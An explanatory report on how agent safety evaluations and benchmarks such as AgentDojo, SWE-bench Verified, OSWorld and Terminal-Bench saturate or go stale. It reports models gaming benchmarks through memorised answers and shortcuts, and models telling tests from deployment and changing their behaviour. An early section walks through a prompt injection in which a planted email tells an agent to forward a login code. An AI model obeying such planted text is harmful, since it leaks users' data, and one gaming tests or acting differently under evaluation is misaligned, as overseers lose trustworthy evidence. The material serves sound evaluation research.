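# How long agent safety evaluations stay useful as AI agents improve

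## What agent safety evaluations measure and what ends their usefulness

An agent safety evaluation tests whether an AI system that acts through tools can do, will do, or can be made to do something dangerous. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), organisations use the results to decide whether to deploy a system, widen its scope, give it more autonomy, or roll it back. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which, read plainly, implies that a test can go out of date.

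How soon that happens depends on what the test consists of and on what people want to conclude from it.

### The parts of a test

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), turns some of that text into actions. It gives the model a list of tools, runs the ones the model calls, returns the results and sets limits, such as a maximum number of steps. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

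An agent's action space is everything it can do in a given setting. An agent that can only read an inbox has a small action space. If it also has a tool for sending mail, it can leak what it reads, and a command line lets it run programs.

A test puts the agent in an environment, usually a sealed copy of a workplace filled with invented data, and gives it a task. A grader, which may be a short program, another AI model or a person, then marks the attempt. The score combines marks from repeated attempts at many tasks. Whoever will act on the score should decide in advance how to respond if it is high or low. A task suite is a fixed set of tasks, environments and graders used together.

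### An email agent, from instruction to grade

This small invented test follows a pattern for attacks on agents from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The environment is an inbox with six unread messages. One contains a login code from a bank. Another, from a stranger, looks like a meeting invitation, but a sentence in the middle tells the assistant to forward the latest login code to an outside address before doing anything else. This attack is called prompt injection. It hides instructions in material an agent reads to make the agent act against its user. It can work because a language model receives its user's requests and the text of strangers' emails as one stream of words, with no formal boundary between instructions and data.

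The run begins with the user's instruction to summarise their unread mail. The harness sends this to the model along with descriptions of three tools, for listing, reading and sending messages. The model calls the listing tool, and the harness returns six subject lines. The model then reads the messages one by one, and the fourth contains the planted sentence. After reading it, the model may continue summarising, or it may call the sending tool with the login code and the stranger's address.

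When the model stops, the grader compares the summary with the six messages to check whether the agent did its job, and searches the sent folder for a message to the stranger that contains the code. Debenedetti and colleagues prefer fixed checks like these to an AI grader, because the planted text that fooled the agent might fool that grader too. The attack success rate is the share of attacks after which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so if the code goes out in 12 runs of 100, the rate is 12%. A company might have decided to let the agent into customers' inboxes only if that rate stays under 1%.

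Searching the sent folder for leaked code cannot distinguish an agent that read the planted sentence and ignored it from one that muddled a tool call and never opened the message. Both runs count as safe, and the second kind is common. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) put seven models through 356 tasks with real tools and found that roughly 35 to 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached a point where anything unsafe could happen, typically because it got lost on a website, failed to log in or misused a tool. The paper's rule-based grader marked those runs safe, and an AI model had to read the full record of each run to separate incompetence from good behaviour. A safety test therefore also needs the check on the summary. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, notes that very primitive agents would score highly on another double-graded suite if it measured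 only security.

A few words for the range of a score will be needed throughout. The highest score a test can register is its ceiling, the lowest its floor, and headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. If the best agent completes 38 of 50 tasks, headroom appears to be 24 percentage points. It could be less. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects every correct answer to four of the tasks: no agent can then get past 92%, and the real headroom is 16 points. A suite is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the scores no longer tell them apart. (With attack success rates the good end is the floor, so the crowding happens at zero.)

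Faults in a test can account for most of its apparent headroom. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where the answer key had more decimal places, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less constraining harness, the same model scored 95%.

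### Can do, will do, can be made to do

The same inbox could serve three quite different tests, and it matters which of them produced a given score.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an agent is able to do something harmful, regardless of whether it would choose to. For example, testers might take a version of the model without its usual refusals and directly ask it to send a tailored phishing email to everyone the user is meeting this week. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines capability similarly, counting a model as capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says evaluators typically run these tests before safeguards are in place and may use any means of drawing out the ability, including extra training. The results inform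 the choice of safeguards for the model.

A pass shows that the agent can do the task, while a failure shows only that this model, in this harness and with this much effort from the testers, did not. Concluding from a failure that the model is not dangerous requires assuming that the real harm is at least as hard to cause as the test is to pass. Developers have relied heavily on this inference. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 acknowledged that models' own limitations had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy, and warned that this was about to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are in general not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In any case, developers can no longer argue from failure once models start to pass.

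In a propensity evaluation, nobody asks the agent to cause harm. For example, the agent might have to get an invoice approved by noon while the manager isn't answering, and have a tool that sends mail in the manager's name. The evaluation tests whether it forges the approval. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses this kind of set-up. Its tools simulate dangerous abilities, so a model needs no special skill to misuse them, and follow-up messages add pressure if the task remains undone. The score supports a claim about how often the agent misbehaves in situations like these.

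Such a test stays useful only while its scenarios tempt the agent and seem real to it. A more capable agent may find an honest way to get the approval and never face the choice. Or it may notice that the manager, the company and the invoice are all fake. Some models can already tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert review. Conditions outside the test also change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that where an agent may meet any number of unknown counterparties, propensity results based on historical data can go stale, and the deployer has to fall back on capability tests. Those tests offer less reassurance if agents can by then do what they test for.

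The original email test, with the planted sentence, is a safeguard evaluation, which measures whether refusals, filters and other defences hold against misuse or attack. In some safeguard tests, the user's own request is malicious. *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, is one such test, and it scores both whether an agent refuses and whether it can still finish the task once an attacker has overcome its refusals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports that are separate from its Capabilities Reports, which cover whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

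A good result on a safeguard test means that the defences held against the particular attacks used, over the number of attempts made. Both conditions can greatly affect the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran AgentDojo's tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. In a further experiment described in CAISI's *Technical Blog*, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate over five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. A safeguard test can therefore stop being useful because every model passes it or because its attacks are outdated. Outdated attacks are harder to spot because the scores look reassuring.

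### Useful life depends on the decision

The useful life of a test is the time from its first use until it can no longer support the decision its makers built it for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the last step from a score to an action as a claim that needs its own defence, namely that given a score *s*, one should apply the decision rule *d*(*s*) for some stated purpose. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) ties validity to a proposed interpretation and use of a benchmark, not to the benchmark alone. We can therefore judge whether a suite "still works" only for a stated purpose.

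Suppose a company has 50 phishing tasks and requires strong safeguards, rather than ordinary ones, for any model that completes at least 20% of them. Four successive models score 8%, 31%, 96% and 97%.

| Decision | When the suite stops helping |
|---|---|
| Does this model need strong safeguards? | After the 31% model. The answer is yes, and later models only repeat it |
| Is the new model more dangerous than the last? | At 96%. The single point up to 97% could hide a large jump in ability |
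| Has an update or a change of harness broken something? | Possibly never. A sudden fall to 60% would still be worth investigating |

The bottom row shows why a saturated test may still be useful. Anthropic's engineers recommend that suites with high pass rates "graduate" into regression suites, which teams run continually to catch backsliding. A set of old attacks that every model now resists can serve a similar purpose, since it would reveal whether a new model had lost a defence. Neither can measure how much further models have advanced. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, a variant without refusals took a test of running influence campaigns and scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured success against simulated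 people. The high score was a reason for concern, but it could not establish whether the model had reached the threshold.

An unsaturated test can be even more misleading. CAISI's 11% was nowhere near either end of the scale, but it was a badly wrong measure of what a determined attacker could do. Capability scores can also be wrong in the middle of the scale. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of a capability only while success still requires that capability. They audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks and found many shortcuts. In one task, meant to make the agent discover an efficient sorting procedure, the agent wrote out a published solution and got full marks (a score of 1). Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

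For safety, the direction of an error matters more than its size. A shortcut in a dangerous-capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which costs money and causes delay. A grader that rejects correct answers, as CORE-Bench's did, makes a model look less dangerous than it is, which is more worrying. Both faults can go unnoticed for a long time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that many faults are discovered only when a more capable model finds a shortcut nobody anticipated. Evaluators must then change the test and either rerun the older models or give up the comparison over time that made the test worth keeping. A test can therefore stop being useful as soon as a new model arrives, even if scores are still well below the maximum.

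Four developments end an evaluation's usefulness. First, agents outgrow the tasks, so scores bunch near the maximum and evaluators no longer have failures to cite as evidence that a danger is absent. Second, agents become able to complete harmful tasks they used to fail, which shows that their apparent restraint was inability. Third, agents gain tools and interfaces after the evaluation, which can leave its findings incomplete, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Fourth, models recognise the test, have trained on its contents or act outside its bounds, so their behaviour in it no longer indicates how they behave elsewhere.

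## How capability benchmarks run out of room, and how fast

A benchmark is a set of tasks that many groups run on many models to compare scores. Most agent benchmarks test ordinary skills, such as fixing software or working a desktop computer, but they matter for safety because developers treat those skills as a sign of what an agent could do unsupervised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework. Benchmarks also have long public score histories, so they are good evidence of how quickly agents come to solve most of a fixed set of tasks.

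Ott and colleagues mapped benchmark saturation across AI research in a 2022 *Nature Communications* study, but they did not define saturation numerically.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top scores are near the ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. If the scores are close together but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Stagnation can end. If five models score about 30% because they all lack the same skill, a new kind of model that has it will pull ahead. Akhtar and Reuel's 2026 slides for the paper give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition doesn't use human scores, since a benchmark can still separate models long after they have all overtaken people.

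The index starts from the standard error, an estimate of how far luck in the choice of tasks could have moved a score. For a model that passes a share s of n tasks:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

In ordinary statistics, α would be 1 and n_eff would be the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 by default, so 400 tasks count as 20. They chose this because the benchmarks they studied ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α at 1, the largest would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

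The next step compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. The paper sorts values of S into five bands: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. A benchmark counts as saturated if S is 0.7 or higher.

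Suppose a suite has 400 tasks, the best agent scores 80% and the fifth-best 74%. The value of α then decides nearly everything.

| α | 400 tasks count as | SE_Δ | R | S | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59.4 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.3 points | 0.45 | 0.82 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 3.0 points | 2.02 | 0.02 | Low |

With α = 1, the six-point gap is just over twice its standard error, which is just enough to conclude that the two agents differ. With the default setting, the same gap is less than half a standard error, and the suite falls in the high-saturation band. To leave that band with the same two scores, the suite would need about 1,200 tasks, and to reach the low band, about 14,000. Agent benchmarks are far smaller, because each task needs its own working environment and grader. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, has 66 tasks.

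To check these choices, the paper recalculates the index with different settings. It reports the rank correlation between the new and old benchmark rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, and how many benchmarks stay in the same band.

| Change to the default index | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Third-best model instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
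| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues find the correlations reassuring, and note that most benchmarks that change band move only to a neighbouring one. That's fair for the ranking. But raising α can only lower the index, so all 49 of the 60 benchmarks that change band at α = 1 become less saturated. It seems safe to use the index to compare how crowded benchmarks are at the top, but any count of how many "are saturated" depends heavily on the value of α, which the authors chose as a compromise.

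The bands also sit oddly with the paper's own test of whether two models differ, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. That corresponds to an S of about 0.02, so nearly the whole "low" band consists of benchmarks that fail the test. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, scores 0.22, and the paper credits it with strong discriminative power. Its R is 1.23. (The formula is too pessimistic in another respect. It treats the models as though each had sat a different random set of tasks, when in fact they all sit the same ones, and a task-by-task comparison would usually pick out smaller differences.)

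A more basic limitation is that nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. This automatically puts the best model at the ceiling, so their index doesn't measure the second half of their definition of saturation, closeness to the ceiling. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the top model scores 99.2%, gets an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly, gets 0.99, although the best models score only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably attribute LiveBench's result to stagnation, but they had to look at the raw scores to do so.

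### Sixty benchmarks and few agents

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks. To choose them, they went through 61 model reports from major developers and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those with regular use, clear scoring and a current leaderboard, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults. At the default setting, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

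Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than 60 months old and 42.9% of those less than 24 months old. The difference was smaller than talk of benchmarks "ageing" would suggest, and it was not statistically significant. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. Even so, more than two in five of the youngest benchmarks could no longer separate the top models, by this measure, within two years of release.

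The study's other main predictor of saturation is test set size, and larger sets are less saturated. Some of this must come from the saturation formula, which includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have the same top scores but one has sixteen times as many questions, the larger one will have half the standard error and a lower saturation index. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that size slows models' progress, though it is still useful to know that small test sets lose their ability to distinguish between top models sooner.

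Several features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Benchmarks with more-cited papers were more saturated. Both of these differences faded once the analysis accounted for age.

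Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how long public and private benchmarks last, and this finding has had the most attention. Many people expect private test sets to last longer because models can't train on questions they have never seen. Akhtar and colleagues' slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could miss a large effect, so the result leaves the question open. It is reasonable to conclude that keeping a test set private doesn't guarantee that it will last, since models can become good at the skill it tests.

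Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the paper lists ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, as two that had held up. This advantage may be temporary. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and harder benchmark in the ARC-AGI family.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to agent safety evaluations. The study covered only text-based tests, which excludes agents that work from screenshots. Four of the 60 benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, τ²-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. One, AIR-Bench, tests safety, using risk categories from regulations and company policies, but none of the 60 tests the safety of an agent. For agents, the histories of individual benchmarks are more informative than the averages.

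### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. Its tasks come from 12 Python projects, where users report bugs in descriptions called issues and somebody later submits a fix, usually with tests. An agent receives the text of a resolved issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to repair the code. The repaired code must then pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

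Many of the original tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and in August 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33% of them at launch. Within a year or so the best score was 74.9%, and nearly every major developer was reporting scores on the benchmark.

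Progress then slowed, with the best score taking another six months to reach 80.9%, and OpenAI began to question whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its staff selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints in Python code. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description left out. One such task was based on a code change that fixed three bugs, and its description covered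 only the third, but the tests checked all three.

The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole suite. If an agent with no inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have about three points of headroom left instead of 19. The audit did not look for faults in another 362 tasks because o3 solved them consistently.

But models did have information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't require. The model's written reasoning stated that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. Information about the fix was evidently in its training data.

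OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details that a model could only know from having seen the answer. All three models could recite some of these details. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the repair, including the exact line numbers. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the total effect on the scores is uncertain.

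Strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so by February 2026 a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified could have understated or overstated skill. On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

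Scores kept rising anyway. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, from a leaderboard where developers had reported 99 of the 100 entries themselves. CodingFleet, another vendor, disputes this and gives 93.9%, for Claude Mythos Preview, as the highest figure Anthropic had published. Both scores are about ten points above the 84% ceiling. To score that high, a model has to pass about fifty tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered seriously faulty. A very good programmer might guess a few of the missing names from each project's conventions, but guessing is unlikely to account for fifty.

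OpenAI's suggested replacement was SWE-bench Pro, a set of similar but longer tasks. OpenAI's memory probes found fewer leaks there, and no model could recite a complete repair. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the September 2025 paper that introduced the test, reported a top score of 23.3%, by GPT-5. The test remained OpenAI's preferred one for less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score had reached 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

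In this second audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken. A separate panel of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken. Some of the tests had the opposite fault from `get_annotation` and checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and attributed much of the problem to the source material. Programmers who write a test alongside a fix want to check that particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make the test fair to an outsider who solves the problem differently.

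Developers still quote SWE-bench Pro scores, but how much room the benchmark has left depends on which scores are used. In September 2026, Morph, a vendor that tracks the scores, listed a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves about 10 points. The best result on a leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, which leaves about 38. These are different models, so the gap isn't due only to the harness.

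### Desktops, websites and terminals

Tests of agents that operate a screen are also running out of room, though scores on them started lower. WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The best agent in the original paper completed 14% of them, and people completed 78%. By January 2025 OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent had reached 58%.

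OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks on real operating systems, many of them involving several applications. The best agent at the time scored 12%, against 72% for people. The maintainers rebuilt it in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified and, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks model scores, fixed more than 300 faults. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, which in August 2026 listed an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Both scores are far above the human figure, which was evidently not a ceiling, but with only about ten points left to gain, the suite can reveal little about the next model.

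The team responded by making the tasks longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for a typical one, according to Epoch AI. Benchmarks for phone agents have also moved to longer tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld as having reached a "saturation point" for specialised agents on simple single-app tasks, with MobileWorld restoring some headroom through longer tasks across several apps.

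Some of OSWorld 2.0's new headroom comes from how it is scored. Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, and an agent can earn partial credit for each one or, under a stricter rule, credit only for tasks it finishes completely. Steel, which keeps another leaderboard, lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% of the partial credit but finished 31.4% of the tasks. The same run therefore leaves 32 or 69 points of headroom, depending on the rule. The strict score is suited to testing whether an agent can do a whole job alone, but it would be a poor guide to what the agent could do with a person helping when it gets stuck. A low strict score can also rise very quickly once an agent stops failing at the last few checkpoints.

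Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line in an isolated computer and a task, such as building the core of an operating system from source. The first version, released in May 2025, had 80 tasks. Claude Opus 4 solved 43% within days, and Terminal-Bench (2025) reported 52% for the commercial agent Warp a month later. The maintainers replaced this version in November, long before agents had reached the maximum score. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they wanted the test to remain difficult for the best agents and that some tasks had become unreliable. One depended on YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution might work one day and fail the next.

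The second version of Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks and lasted about seven months. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), by the outside evaluator Vals AI, declares the benchmark saturated with a best score of 73.2%. Faulty tasks may explain part of the remaining 27 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, including time limits too tight for valid solutions. GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% on the original version and 78.2% on the repaired one in the same harness, though different groups ran the two tests. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent.

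Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched in July 2026 with 74 new, harder tasks, and the same models' scores spread out again. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0. Grok 4.5, which had been slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, fell behind it. Because scores on version 2.1 were near the ceiling, it had obscured a large difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and may have ranked Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 in the wrong order.

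In August the maintainers cut the set to 66 tasks and called the result version 4.0. Of the eight tasks they dropped, only two had saturated, which by Terminal-Bench's definition means that every model in the latest generation of every family solved the task five times out of five. They dropped two more because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of faults. They also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. These changes raised Fable 5's score in the same harness from 33.8% to 44.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 34.4% to 37.3%. A reader who saw the two Fable 5 scores without the version numbers would think the agent had improved by ten points in a month.

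These two versions also provide a real test of the saturation index, S. On an official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the top five entries ran from 83.4% to 78.2% (three models, two of them entered twice with different harnesses), which gives an S of 0.92 at the default setting. On the 4.0 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, after a run of new models in September, the top five ran from 64.8% to 57.9%, and S is again 0.92. Yet the first suite was almost used up, while the second had 35 points to go and spread 23 models over more than 50 points. Setting α = 1 gives 0.46 and 0.51, which distinguishes the two suites no better. The index also jumped without the tasks becoming less useful. It would have been 0.53 at the launch of version 3.0, because only two models were ahead of the pack, but by the end of September rival companies had released several strong models close together.

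### How fast the room goes

The table gives the best scores, rounded. The versions of Terminal-Bench are separate tests, so comparing scores across them doesn't measure progress.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score near release | Close to its ceiling | Later best score | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | Feb 2026, at 81% | 94 or 95%, June 2026 | OpenAI stopped reporting it |
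| SWE-bench Pro | Sept 2025 | 23% | Mid-2026, at 80% | 90%, Sept 2026 (Morph) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12% | About May 2026, at 83% (gentic.news) | 90%, Aug 2026 (Yutori) | Maintainers repaired it, then built a longer test |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 43% | Replaced first | 52%, June 2025 | Maintainers replaced it after six months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Nov 2025, repaired May 2026 | 83% on 2.1 | Mid-2026 | 88% on 2.1, Oct 2026 (Vals AI) | Maintainers wrote a new set of tasks |
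| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1 | Aug 2026 | 54% | Not yet | 71% on 4.1 (Snorkel AI) | Maintainers revise it continuously |

OSWorld took about two years to get close to its ceiling, SWE-bench Verified 18 months and SWE-bench Pro less than a year. The pace is probably increasing, since the later benchmarks started with harder tasks and still approached their ceilings sooner. But a few benchmarks that stopped being useful for different reasons can't give a reliable rate. Faulty tests ended the usefulness of both versions of SWE-bench at least as much as high scores did, and one company's audits largely determined the dates.

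Most of the gain on a benchmark comes in the middle of the scale. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about 42 points in the first year, or 3.5 a month, then slowed to one point a month as they approached the range where the faulty tasks lay. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, about seven a month. A benchmark at 40% can therefore be much closer to running out of room than the remaining 60 points suggest. When scores level off at 80%, the models may have stopped improving or the remaining tasks may be broken, and the curve looks the same either way. OpenAI needed six engineers per task to find out which it was.

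New tasks also take time to write. The Terminal-Bench team called for contributions to version 3.0 in March 2026, and more than 100 people helped write and review the 74 tasks released in July. The best agent solved 34% of them at launch. By late September, the best score on the repaired set was 65%. Repairs explain part of that rise, about ten points for Fable 5, but scores on the same 66 tasks also rose from 44.5% to 64.8% across the Anthropic models released between June and September, in less time than the tasks had taken to write.

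## When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability

When models score near the maximum on a coding benchmark, their ranking becomes unclear. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, scores that high also remove part of a developer's case for releasing a model, because much of that case has been that the model fails such tests. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced agents, says AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe.

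### The argument from failure

Written out in full, the rule-out argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The test is no harder than the danger, so any model able to cause the harm could also pass the test.
2. The model had a fair chance. If it could have passed, the testers would have seen it pass.
3. The model failed.
4. Therefore the model can't cause the harm.

LAB-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024, asks models to fix errors in written instructions for laboratory experiments, among other things. A model that can't do this is unlikely to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, so a low score is reassuring. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on these questions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access, so the test stopped providing that reassurance after about two months. This result did not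 show that o1-preview could help anyone make a weapon, since correcting written instructions is only one of the many skills such a project needs.

A test that is much easier than a dangerous task can rule out the dangerous capability only while agents fail the test. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim a length may or may not be able to cross it.

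Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability, and that a model with the capability would pass the test 95% of the time. How much they learn from the test depends on how often models without the capability also pass.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Suspicion after a failure | Suspicion after a pass |
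|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

While few harmless models pass, the test is informative in both directions, and a pass is alarming. Once ordinary progress has carried nearly every model past it, a pass moves the suspicion from 20% to 21%, which is to say hardly at all. (The starting suspicion should also be higher by then, since the models are better at everything.)

The easier a test is than the dangerous task, the stronger the evidence from a failure that the model can't do that task, but the sooner models will pass the test. A test nearly as hard as the task would stay useful longer, but it costs more to build, and evaluators have to defend the claim that it isn't harder than the task in some way they overlooked.

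Evaluators have to work to establish the second premise for every new model. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of development tasks before it runs the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model ran out of its budget of tokens, the units in which models read and write text. Even so, METR found differences when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. It compared five models in both, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so the set-up presumably caused some of their failures in Inspect.

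Chan expected the safety argument to shift from what a model can't do at all to what it can't do while people watch it very closely. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of such oversight, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Judging by METR's tests, his prediction was off by a few months at most.

### How METR computes a time horizon

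Many of METR's tests help assess whether an agent could carry out long technical projects alone, such as the research that improves AI models. METR summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that its statistical model predicts an agent will complete half the time. If a worrying project would take experts months and an agent's time horizon is an hour, the agent seems to fall far short of being able to do the project alone.

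METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

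An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family, so that 20 variants of one problem count as about four and a half tasks instead of 20.

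Take an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1. The formula predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Rearranging it gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

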